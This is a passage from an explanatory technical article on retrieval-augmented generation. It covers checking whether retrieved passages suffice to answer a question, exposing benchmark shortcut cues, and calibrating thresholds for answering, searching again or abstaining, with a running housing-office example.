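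Passages can be sufficient even when the answer they contain is wrong. If the search returns only the outdated leaflet, the context is sufficient to answer the tenant's question about the deadline, but the answer it supports, 45 days, is wrong. If the search returns both the leaflet and the current law, the passages contradict each other and are insufficient unless their dates show which one applies. A later section deals with wrong passages.

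### Asking a language model to judge

Joren and colleagues automated this judgment by prompting a model, which they call an "autorater". The model first lists the questions it would need to settle to reach an answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic. It then answers them one by one, writes an explanation and ends with 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

To test it, they labelled 115 questions and contexts by hand. They deliberately included difficult cases, such as contexts that mention the person or place in the question but don't contain the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in the prompt, agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases. The table also shows each method's number of false positives and false negatives, calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

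| Method | Needs the true answer? | Accuracy | Insufficient contexts passed | Sufficient contexts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judging model | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| TRUE-NLI, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Searching the context for the true answer | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

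TRUE-NLI is an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. Both it and the text search compare the passages with the true answer, so they can help label a test set but cannot run at the gate. FLAMe can, and it costs less to run than Gemini, but it accepts only short inputs. Joren and colleagues therefore split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if FLAMe rated any one chunk sufficient. This procedure is unsuited to answers spread over several chunks. For example, if Bong's name and birth year fell into different chunks, neither chunk would be sufficient.

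With 115 cases, the 93% could easily be off by five points in either direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. The test still shows that a model can make this judgment fairly well without seeing an answer.

Joren and colleagues then applied the autorater to standard benchmarks. In a sample from the part of MuSiQue whose questions are supposed to be answerable from the supplied passages, it labelled only 44.6% of the contexts as sufficient. The autorater will have mislabelled some of the rest, but the figure is low enough to make the dataset's own "answerable" label doubtful.

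Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the autorater returns 0, because models answer many questions correctly from insufficient passages. They instead combine the autorater's label with the model's own confidence, a method the next section covers.

### RINSE: three ways to fall short

This type of check takes a lot of compute because the judging model writes out its reasoning for every question. When Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt on a small local model with 1.5 billion parameters, it took about 5.6 seconds per question and performed barely better than chance. They built a faster scorer, RINSE, which generates no text.

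RINSE has three components, which Chen and colleagues call readers, each for a different way that passages can fail to answer a question.

The first failure is that the passages omit part of what the question asks. The content reader splits the question into overlapping windows of four word pieces. For each window, it finds the best match in any passage, both by shared words, with rare words counting more, and by a small reranker's score. A final step turns the pattern of good and bad matches into one number. In the tenant's question, the windows about the deposit would match well and those about interest would match badly.

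Passages can also be on topic without containing a possible answer. The span reader is a model trained to extract an answer from text or return "no answer". For each passage, it compares the score of the best stretch of text with the score of "no answer", and RINSE keeps the largest difference across passages.

In the remaining case, no passage suffices alone but several suffice together. The latent reader feeds the question and the five best passages into a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and records the model's internal state, a vector, at one layer after the last token. Chen and colleagues had earlier computed a direction by averaging the difference between such vectors for sufficient and insufficient passages. The reader's score is how far the new vector lies along this direction.

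These raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, since more text offers more chances of a good match. RINSE therefore subtracts the score that is typical for a set of that size, puts the three results on a common scale and adds them:

s(q, E) = Σᵣ [hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

q is the question, E is the set of passages and |E| is the number of passages. The sum runs over the three readers, and hᵣ is the raw score from reader r. The size correction, cᵣ(|E|) = αᵣ + βᵣ log(1 + |E|), is a trend fitted to the training data. μᵣ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of that reader's corrected scores in the same data.

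This example uses invented numbers for the question about interest. The content reader scores the four passages at 1.4, where 2.0 is typical for a set of four. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its contribution is (1.4 − 2.0 − 0) / 0.5 = −1.2. The span reader contributes +0.4, because "one month's rent" looks a little like an answer, and the latent reader contributes −1.0. The total is −1.8, which is evidence that the passages do not suffice.

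The training sets contained at most 22 passages, while one test dataset had sets of up to 120. Extending the logarithmic trend to sets that large led to overcorrection. Chen and colleagues therefore padded training sets with up to 100 passages from other questions, which made the sets larger without changing their correct labels, and fitted a separate curve for large sets. These steps and a change to the latent reader's training raised the score on that dataset from 0.673 to 0.773.

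### How well RINSE ranks passages

Those last figures are pairwise accuracies. Chen and colleagues pair cases built from the same source example, one with sufficient passages and one without, and compute the share of pairs in which the sufficient case gets the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

They made or collected the pairs in several ways. Some pairs keep the question but replace a needed passage with a related one, as in the *Parasite* example. Others delete a needed passage, or keep the passages and change the question, for instance by asking where the director was born instead of when. For each dataset, they fitted the content reader's final step, the latent reader's direction and the scaling without using any records from that dataset.

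| Dataset | What differs within a pair | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | The question | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| IIRC | The question and often the passages | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| NeoQA | A needed article is missing | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| HotpotQA | Another passage replaces a needed one | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | Another passage replaces a needed one | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
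| New Wikipedia articles | The question | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

Self-RAG was the best of ten earlier methods on average. Chen and colleagues used its 7-billion-parameter classifier, which judges whether each passage is relevant. GPT-6 Luna, the frontier model in the comparison, received Joren and colleagues' prompt through an API. It returns only yes or no, which lowers its score because it gave both sides of a pair the same label in 26% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each tie counts as half. This matters less to an operator who only needs a yes or no than the table suggests.

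RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one GPU. The slowest 5% of questions take more than 600 milliseconds, mostly because of the reranker. RINSE needs no API call, so private documents can stay on the operator's machines.

RINSE's weakest result, 0.684 on SQuAD 2.0, matters most for the housing office. People wrote that dataset's unanswerable questions while looking at the passage, so the questions use the passage's vocabulary but ask for something it does not contain. The tenant's question about interest on a deposit does the same. Self-RAG and GPT-6 Luna did better than RINSE on this dataset, as did RINSE's latent reader alone, at 0.712.

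Summing the readers is also a compromise on NeoQA, where the content reader alone scored 0.799, above the full sum. The span reader lowered the sum there. It was close to chance because news articles still contain many plausible names and dates after the needed one is removed. Chen and colleagues keep the weights equal because the kind of gap isn't known in advance in a deployed system, and because dropping any reader lowered the average.

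Results on NeoQA also support checking coverage before generation. Its news events are fictional, so a model cannot have learned them in training. Four methods that judge a generated answer, for example by the probability the model assigned to its own words, scored between 0.503 and 0.520. The small model's confidence was about the same with or without the needed article.

Extra passages make the check less accurate. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 unrelated passages to both sides of every pair, average accuracy fell from 0.847 to 0.804, and accuracy on IIRC fell from 0.925 to 0.790. Retrieving more passages may bring in a missing fact, but it also makes the remaining gaps harder to detect.

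### A good ranking is not yet a threshold

The gate has to decide about one question at a time, with no paired case to compare it with. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this. Imagine two questions with these scores:

| | Score with sufficient passages | Score with insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Question B | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The sufficient passages score higher for both questions, so pairwise accuracy is 1. But no single threshold classifies all four cases correctly. At a threshold of 0.75, the check wrongly passes A when its passages are insufficient and wrongly blocks B when its passages are sufficient. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 corrects only the error on B, and raising it to 1.5 corrects only the error on A.

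Chen and colleagues also tested RINSE as a gate in front of twelve language models, with a threshold chosen on training data. The models were instructed to abstain when the documents lacked the answer. On average, they answered 63.6% of questions with insufficient passages without the gate and 51.1% with it. On questions with sufficient passages, the share answered fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. The gate removed about a fifth of the answers given on insufficient passages and about a tenth of those given on sufficient ones. It also reduced generation time by 13.3%. The overall benefit is much smaller than an average pairwise accuracy of 0.837 might suggest.

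RINSE's score also doesn't fit the deposit policy's threshold of 0.7, which assumes a scale from 0 to 1. The score is a sum that can be negative and has no natural cut-off. The office would have to use its own questions to choose a threshold, or first convert the scores to probabilities.

### Cues that make a test too easy

All these figures depend on how the researchers made the insufficient cases. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) noted in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* that many question-answering datasets lack examples aimed at recognising irrelevant excerpts. Researchers therefore remove passages, swap them or change the question, and each of these edits can leave a cue that reveals the label.

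Chen and colleagues measured this with a deliberately crude scorer, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. They first paired each SQuAD 2.0 passage with questions it could answer and questions about something else, and the scorer separated the two almost perfectly (0.993). When they replaced the unrelated questions with unanswerable ones that people had written about the same passage, the result fell to 0.573, close to chance. Testing only with unrelated questions would have made word counting look like an excellent coverage check.

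Replacing a passage also leaves a cue. In HotpotQA, the typical substitute contained 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced. A scorer based only on the passage with the fewest question words reached 0.941 there, higher than RINSE. On IIRC, counting the passages alone reached 0.891.

Chen and colleagues checked how much RINSE might depend on such cues by looking at pairs in which a cue was equal on both sides. On HotpotQA, RINSE fell from 0.853 to 0.776 when the word cue was equal. On IIRC, it fell from 0.926 to 0.773 when both sides had the same number of passages, which put it level with GPT-6 Luna. Such pairs may also be harder for other reasons. RINSE still beat the other local methods on all of them, but its headline average probably overstates its performance somewhat.

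Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, found an even worse case of this weakness in their own tests. Their system checks whether the passages support a draft answer, so it belongs at the gate before release. They first tested it on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, which they adapted by removing or replacing evidence. A baseline that measured only word overlap scored 1.4 times as high as their system, and one that measured only length scored 1.2 times as high. They dropped SciFact as a main test and built another from HotpotQA, where the best crude baseline reached 68% of their system's score.

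Qiu and colleagues' system did well on that second test, with a macro-F1 of 0.895 against 0.728 for GPT-4o. Macro-F1 here averages performance over supported, refuted and insufficient answers, and a perfect score is 1. They then tried both on HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers with and without hallucinations. GPT-4o scored 0.739 at finding the unsafe answers, and their system scored 0.334. A check can therefore do well on a carefully built test and still do badly on more natural text.

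### Testing a coverage check on real questions

Suppose the housing office tests its check with 50 questions about deposits and 50 about football, passports and cookery. A check that counts shared words will pass this test, and so will one that requires a minimum retrieval score. The office would still learn little about how either check handles the tenant's question on interest, which shares "landlord" and "deposit" with every passage the search returns.

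Off-topic questions deserve a rule. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues propose a lightweight gate that compares each question's embedding with those of the whole collection. The gate detects questions outside the collection's subject. A missing fact within that subject is a different problem, so the office should report the two results separately.

To test whether the check detects missing facts, the office can take questions that its documents answer and replace the passage that contains the answer with another of similar length on the same subject. It can also ask staff to write questions that a given leaflet almost answers. It should then run some crude scorers on the same test, such as word overlap, text length and number of passages. If one of them does nearly as well as the real check, the test is too easy.

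The labels also need care, because a common shortcut can label sufficient search results as insufficient. The shortcut is to list certain passages as the right ones for each question and label a search result insufficient if it contains none of them. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tested this on RECOR, a benchmark of conversations. In one case, a user asked why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search found a passage that answered the question by explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. That passage was not on the benchmark's list, so the shortcut would reward a system for refusing to answer.

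As search improves, results without a marked passage are more likely to contain the answer anyway, because better search finds it in passages that nobody marked. A language model judged that 28% of these results contained the answer with the weakest of four search methods and 72% with the strongest. Judgments by several other models showed the same trend, though its size varied. On MTRAG, a benchmark whose passages people had marked, the share rose from 23% to about 40%.

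The shortcut can also make the wrong check look best. With one of the search methods, the top retrieval score had an AUROC of 0.73 under the shortcut's labels, compared with 0.63 for the best language model given the passages. When Kochergin and Konovalov relabelled the results by their content, a language model came out ahead with 0.74. The shortcut's labels record whether the search found the marked passages, and the search's own scores are good at predicting that.

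Kochergin and Konovalov cite Chen and colleagues' paper as an example of this labelling. The criticism also applies to a further test, in which RINSE scored 0.813 and Self-RAG 0.674 on 3,149 pairs of results from two real search methods. In each pair, only one result contained all the marked passages. Some of the other results probably contained the answer anyway, so the true figure could differ. Holdcroft and colleagues' AUROC figures also depend on marked passages. Such labels tend to make retrieval scores look better, which strengthens their finding that the top score performed poorly but makes the advantage of the gap less certain.

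The safest labels come from people who read the passages the system retrieved. The office could draw a few hundred questions from its logs, split each into parts as the deposit policy does, and have staff mark whether the passages answer each part. If it replaced its search method, it would have to repeat some of this work, because the new method would return different passages for the same questions.

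## Turning a score into a decision to answer, search again or abstain

The operator has to choose the threshold that a check's score must reach for the system to answer. At both gates, a higher threshold prevents more errors but withholds more correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with formalising this trade-off, and Geifman and El-Yaniv with studying it for neural networks.

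### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a system answers only questions that score at least τ. This threshold determines the system's answer rate and its risk, which is the share of its answers that are wrong, or one minus reliable accuracy. Plotting risk against answer rate for all thresholds gives the risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" means the answer rate. If the score is unrelated to errors, the curve is flat, because answering fewer questions leaves the same proportion of errors. With a useful score, risk falls as the answer rate falls.

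In an invented example, 1,000 questions reach the gate before generation, and 700 of them have sufficient passages. If the model answered everything, it would get 10% of those 700 wrong and 60% of the other 300. The gate blocks 80% of the insufficient cases and 10% of the sufficient ones. Within each group, it is assumed to block would-be right and wrong answers at the same rate.

| | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages | Total |
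|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Errors without the gate | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Questions blocked | 70 | 240 | 310 |
| Errors that remain | 63 | 36 | 99 |
| Correct answers that remain | 567 | 24 | 591 |
| Correct answers withheld | 63 | 96 | 159 |

Errors fall from 250 in 1,000 answers to 99 in 690, so the risk falls from 25% to 14.3% and the answer rate from 100% to 69%. Other thresholds on the same score might give these points:

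| Threshold | Answer rate | Errors | Risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 250 | 25.0% | 0 |
| Low | 83% | 158 | 19.0% | 78 |
| Middle (the gate above) | 69% | 99 | 14.3% | 159 |
| High | 50.5% | 58 | 11.5% | 303 |

As the threshold rises, the system withholds more correct answers for each additional error it prevents. The low threshold prevents 92 errors and withholds 78 correct answers, while moving from the middle threshold to the high one prevents only 41 more errors and withholds 144 more correct answers.

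A coverage check also cannot predict when the model will misread a good passage, whatever the threshold. Even a perfect check, which blocked all 300 insufficient cases and nothing else, would therefore leave 70 errors in 700 answers.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest share of questions a system must decline to reach a target error rate. If each answer is either right or wrong, the base error rate is μ and the target is α, that share is (μ − α) / (1 − α). For a 10% target in the example, it is 0.15 / 0.9, or about 17%. Only a score that singled out wrong answers could achieve this minimum. The perfect coverage check has to decline 30% to reach the same target.

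It also matters which error rate a rule is meant to limit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* distinguishes the probability that the system releases a wrong answer from the error rate among the answers it releases. With the middle threshold, the system gives a wrong answer to 9.9% of all questions, so an operator could truthfully advertise an error rate "under 10%" even though 14.3% of the answers users see are wrong.

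### Whether a withheld correct answer is a loss

The gate in the example blocks 151 wrong answers and 159 right ones. It slightly lowers the system's effective reliability, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from 50% to 49.2%. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the gate is worth having when 151c exceeds 159, which means c is above about 1.05. A tenant who misses a legal deadline because of a wrong answer probably loses far more than one who has to phone the office.

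This calculation counts all 159 withheld answers as losses, but 96 of them were not sufficiently supported by the retrieved passages. Those 96 are losses if the rule is meant to give as many correct answers as possible. If it is meant to ensure that every answer rests on the office's documents, they should have been withheld, and the only losses are the 63 correct answers that had support.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes the stricter view. Its test includes questions whose answers are not in the knowledge base, and it counts any answer to them, even a true one, as leakage from the model's own knowledge. It also penalises errors so that abstaining scores better on average than answering below a stated confidence. For instance, if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −c and an abstention 0, answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c).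 With c = 4, that threshold is 80%, so the model in the example should answer when the passages suffice, where it is right 90% of the time, and abstain when they don't, where it is right 40% of the time.

The 40% assumed in the example is near the low end of the range Joren and colleagues found. The 2024 models they tested were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient context. At 62%, the gate would withhold 212 correct answers to prevent 98 errors.

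Joren and colleagues think the main reason is that the models could already answer many of the questions without the passages. But the models answered some other questions correctly only with the passages. A guess at a yes-or-no question has a fair chance of being right, and a model can complete an answer that a passage gives only in part. One question asked, in effect, who first voiced the character in the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages said that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to that series. In some other cases the rater had mislabelled the passages or the answer.

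### Adding the model's own confidence

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right. The model has to produce an answer before it can make that estimate, so their rule belongs at the gate before release, although the label is available earlier.

For open models, they sample 20 answers to each question and query the model five times about whether an answer is correct. This would be too expensive with proprietary models, so there they use one prompt that asks for the two most likely answers and a probability for each, and keep the likelier one. FLAMe, the smaller judging model described in the previous section, supplies a sufficiency label of 1 or 0. A logistic regression then learns from past errors how much weight to give each signal. In effect, the system answers if

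a × confidence + b × sufficiency ≥ t

where a and b are learned weights and the operator chooses t. With invented values of a = 5, b = 1 and t = 4, the model needs a confidence of 0.8 when the passages are insufficient but only 0.6 when they suffice. The label moves the confidence threshold instead of deciding the matter alone.

This raised accuracy among answered questions by 2–10% for the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest thresholds and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, the label had a weight of zero in the regression, so it added nothing. The model answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues suggest that its confidence already accounted for most of the predictable errors.

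This method suits an operator who wants correct answers from any source. It releases a confident answer even when the passages are insufficient, so an office that requires support for every claim should keep the coverage check as a separate condition.

### Supported, refuted or insufficient

SURE-RAG, Qiu and colleagues' system from the previous section, labels the draft answer itself. The label is "supported" if the retrieved passages entail the answer's main claim, "refuted" if they contradict it, and "insufficient" otherwise, including when the passages lack one step of the argument or conflict with one another.

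An entailment model first estimates the probabilities that each passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. Taking the highest support score can hide a missing step when one passage looks promising, and averaging the scores can hide a clear contradiction when several other passages are neutral. SURE-RAG instead gives a logistic regression features that include the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement. The final score is the probability of "supported" minus a penalty for uncertainty, and the system answers only if the label is "supported" and the score reaches the threshold.

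On their HotpotQA test, Qiu and colleagues also measured the share of released answers that were unsafe, meaning refuted or insufficiently supported.

| Answer rate | Highest score | Average score | SURE-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.8% | 25.9% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 37.8% | 36.0% |
| 70% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

SURE-RAG is clearly better when it answers few questions, but its advantage is gone at a 70% answer rate, probably because the test had few supported cases left to find. Its supported answers amount to about 32% of all questions at both the 50% answer rate (0.5 × 64%) and the 70% rate (0.7 × 45.4%), so nearly all the extra answers were unsafe. However good the score is, an operator cannot safely reach a high answer rate on a set of questions where most drafts lack support.

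SURE-RAG did far worse than GPT-4o on HaluBench, which contains more natural hallucinations. It also scored lower than the best of the simple combining methods (0.334 against 0.486), which used the same entailment model. Qiu and colleagues point to HaluBench's longer answers, different subject matter and labels that do not distinguish refuted answers from those with insufficient evidence.

The three verdicts can still help an orchestrator choose its next step. SURE-RAG abstains on both "refuted" and "insufficient", but a system could rewrite a draft that contradicts the passages and search again when a fact is missing. But if the office's collection lacks the ordinance on interest, repeated searches won't find it, so the policy also needs a limit on searches.

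*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for when to search again in an assistant for Bangladesh's labour law. One component audits claims drafted by other models and can request specific missing provisions. Ordinary software grants a request only if the limit of two rounds of further retrieval has not been reached. Direct factual questions took an average of 1.00 rounds of retrieval and hypothetical cases 1.18, so the system seldom searched again.

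### When refusal is one of several actions

An operator can train a policy to choose an action for each question instead of fixing the order of steps. Nunepalli (2026) tested this with five actions in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. (An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target for something like cost or errors.) Three of the actions retrieve two, five and ten passages respectively and use a "guarded" prompt, which tells the model to answer only from those passages or say that it doesn't know. The fourth retrieves five passages and uses a looser prompt. The fifth refuses before any search, and so before either gate.

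Each action earns a reward:

reward = w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × cost − w₃ × hallucination + w₄ × refusal

The refusal term is positive for a correct refusal and negative for an incorrect one. Nunepalli compared weights that prioritize quality with weights that prioritize low cost. He ran every action on each logged question to find which scored highest, then trained one policy to predict that action. A second version gave more weight to questions where the best action scored much higher than the others. He tested both versions on 200 SQuAD 2.0 questions, using GPT-4.1 nano.

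| Weights | Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Reward | Reward of best fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality first | Plain | 27.5% | 359 | −0.029 | −0.042 |
| Quality first | Margin-weighted | 29.0% | 833 | −0.135 | −0.024 |
| Low cost | Plain | 1.5% | 23 | −0.364 | −0.017 |
| Low cost | Margin-weighted | 0% | 11 | −0.380 | −0.032 |

In every condition, the best fixed action was to retrieve two passages and use the guarded prompt. Only one learned policy beat it, with an accuracy of 27.5% against 25%, a difference of five questions. Under quality-first weights, the margin-weighted policy chose actions that retrieved many passages. It found the answer's text more often, but not often enough to justify the extra retrieval.

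With the low-cost weights, the plain policy refused 94.5% of questions and the margin-weighted one refused them all. Nunepalli attributes this "refusal collapse" to rewards that make refusing attractive without limiting how often the system may refuse. But the collapsed policies scored far lower than the fixed action even on the low-cost reward, so that reward did not favor refusing everything. The training method is one likely cause, because a policy that cannot distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions may settle on the action that is most often best, even if that action scores badly overall.

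The study is small, uses a weak model and reports no confidence intervals, so the exact figures mean little. It still shows why an operator should compare a learned policy with a simple fixed one and set a minimum answer rate on answerable questions. The collapse cut the average question from about 245 tokens to 11, which would have appeared on a cost dashboard as a large saving.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

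None of these methods guarantees a particular error rate. Suppose the office labels some past answers and picks the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of the answers that pass are wrong. The error rate on new answers could still be higher, because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance, and trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look better than it is.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact case in which an earlier published rule of this type exceeds its target error rate. The difficulty is that lowering the threshold can raise or lower the error rate, depending on whether each newly admitted answer is wrong or right. Their remedy starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and goes only a limited number of answers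 beyond it.

Methods called risk control, many of them derived from conformal prediction, choose the threshold from labelled examples (the calibration set) so that a guarantee holds. Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, give a common form:

P(R(τ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

R(τ) is the true error rate among released answers, α is the target error rate, and δ is the permitted chance that calibration produces a threshold whose true error rate is above α. If α and δ are both 10%, at most one calibration in ten would produce a threshold whose true error rate is above 10%.

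The number of labels needed depends on the chance of seeing m answers in a row without an error, which is (1 − α)ᵐ if the true error rate is α. This chance must be at most δ. With α and δ both at 0.1, the office needs 22 error-free answers above a single threshold fixed in advance, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) tests up to 20 thresholds and divides δ among them, which raises the minimum to 51 error-free answers, or about 195 answers if 5% of them are wrong. Balaji studied models that check mathematical reasoning, but the arithmetic is the same for RAG. For the target suggested earlier, that at most one released sentence in a hundred lacks support, a single threshold would require 230 error-free sentences, each from a different answer so that they are independent.

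BalanceRAG applies its guarantee to a system with two thresholds. The model first answers without retrieval, and the orchestrator releases that answer if its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise the system retrieves passages and answers again, and it abstains if the new answer is also too uncertain. Jia and colleagues calibrate the two thresholds together because the whole system's error rate is what matters. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B and a target error rate of 15%, BalanceRAG released 2,073 correct answers with an error rate of 13.8%, compared with 1,876 correct answers from a calibrated system that always retrieved. But on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, always retrieving usually did as well or slightly better.

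"Error" here means disagreement with a reference answer, so the guarantee does not cover whether passages support the answer. BalanceRAG releases many answers that are not based on any passages, which makes it unsuitable for an office that promises citations.

Faria and colleagues use a guarantee at the gate before release. Each claim gets a trust score, a weighted sum of four parts: whether its citations exist among the retrieved passages (0.35), whether the quoted words appear there (0.25), how the passages were retrieved (0.20) and the drafting model's confidence (0.20). From n labelled claims, software then picks the lowest threshold τ that satisfies

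(n / (n + 1)) × F(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where F(τ) is the false-accept rate in the calibration set. With 100 claims and a target of 10%, F(τ) can be at most 9%. If no threshold qualifies, the gate rejects every claim.

The calibrated gate had a measured false-accept rate of 8.1%, against 14.7% when a language model decided directly which claims to accept. It also released an opinion slightly more often, for 99.0% of questions instead of 97.6%. This is good evidence for replacing a model's verdict with a calibrated score, although the calibration claims came from the same collection of questions as the test. The guarantee covers the average over many calibrations, and its proof requires a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. The share of accepted claims that are unfaithful can also rise, so the guarantee does not limit that share to the 10% target.

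Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, try to limit the error rate among released answers, but their guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. With a target of 15%, they measured an error rate of 14.3% on conversational questions, where the system kept 46.2% of its answers, and 13.8% on medical questions, where it kept 58.7%. They tested older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so it could keep more of its answers.

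Other guarantees apply to retrieved passages and drafted claims. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) filters passages before generation so that a relevant one is kept with probability at least 1 − α. This does not ensure that the remaining passages are sufficient or that the answer is right. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that delete doubtful claims from a draft and guarantee that everything left is factual with probability at least 1 − α. An empty answer counts as factual, and at strict settings the filters often left little or nothing useful.

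### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that future questions are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that shuffling old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. Jia and colleagues warn that thresholds may need updating if the questions, the document collection or the model changes substantially.

Balaji calibrated a threshold on one benchmark and applied it to another. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of 45 comparisons where the new task was harder and in none of 27 where it was easier. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the share of fully factual answers fell below the level the method was meant to guarantee when the calibration claims came from a different model. It also fell sharply when they replaced true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guaranteed level but left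 many more answers empty.

Changing the search can do the same even if the questions don't change. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) examined scores based on the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. Such a score can expose an unsupported claim when the retrieved evidence makes that claim less likely, but its meaning depends on whether the search found the evidence. A cut-off that is safe with one search engine could therefore be unsafe with another.

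A guarantee can also hold and still mislead, because a calibration counts as a success even if it finds no acceptable threshold and the system abstains on everything. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure found a threshold in only 0.4% of calibrations, and 69% of those thresholds gave error rates above the target. Most of the failures in his simulations were mild, typically 4–12% above the target in relative terms. But operators only use the thresholds that the procedure finds, so the chance of finding one should be reported with the guarantee.

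If the procedure finds none, a different score may help. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) never obtained a guarantee with a score for how much the evidence influenced the answer, but did on the same data with a hallucination detector that needs less compute.

An exact rule can catch some of the changes that invalidate a threshold. The housing office can store the versions of the model, search index and prompt next to the threshold in its policy, and have the orchestrator raise an alarm when any of them differs from the version in use. These versions stay the same when tenants start asking about a new rent law, so the office also has to keep labelling a sample of recent answers.

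## Telling the model to refuse when evidence is missing

An operator can skip scores and thresholds altogether and simply tell the model when to abstain. This is the most common rule, and it takes about a minute to write. A typical wording is:

> Answer the question using only the passages below. If they do not contain the answer, reply "I don't know."

Like any prompt instruction, telling the model to refuse makes a refusal more likely but doesn't enforce it. The orchestrator doesn't check any condition, so the rule acts at neither gate and refusal is left to the model.

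The orchestrator may not be able to tell whether the model abstained. For example, "The leaflets don't mention interest, but landlords usually owe none" begins as an abstention and ends as an unsupported claim. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) makes the decision readable by having the model enter "answer" or "abstain" in a field, using a format that the software enforces. A rule at the gate before release can then act on that field, for example by showing a standard refusal message. But the model still chooses the value, so if it doesn't notice that evidence is missing, it will enter "answer" and the rule will let the draft through.

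### Twelve small models with the same instruction

Chen and colleagues tested the RINSE gate with 12 open models that have 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Without the gate, and with only an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, individual models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 cases with insufficient evidence and refused up to 29.7% of the 300 cases with sufficient evidence.

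The table shows eight of the twelve. The last column is the refusal rate on insufficient cases minus the refusal rate on sufficient ones, so a model that refused at random would score about 0 and a perfect one would score 100.

| Model | Insufficient cases answered | Sufficient cases refused | Difference in refusal rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 12.7% | 5.6 |
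| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% | 39.6 |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% | 41.7 |

Llama-3.2-1B refused some questions, but it refused cases with sufficient evidence almost as often as cases with insufficient evidence. Qwen3-14B answered fewer insufficient cases than Qwen3-32B, but it also refused more than twice as many sufficient ones.

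The insufficient cases are hard because they come from the same datasets as the RINSE comparison and many lack only one needed fact. When Setiawan removed every passage containing the answer, small models explicitly instructed to abstain answered at most 3% of the questions. Chen and colleagues also cut each passage to 1,600 characters, which may have removed the answer from some "sufficient" cases and made a few refusals correct. The models are small by current standards, so the test is a poor guide to what a frontier model would do.

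### Whether passages make models abstain less

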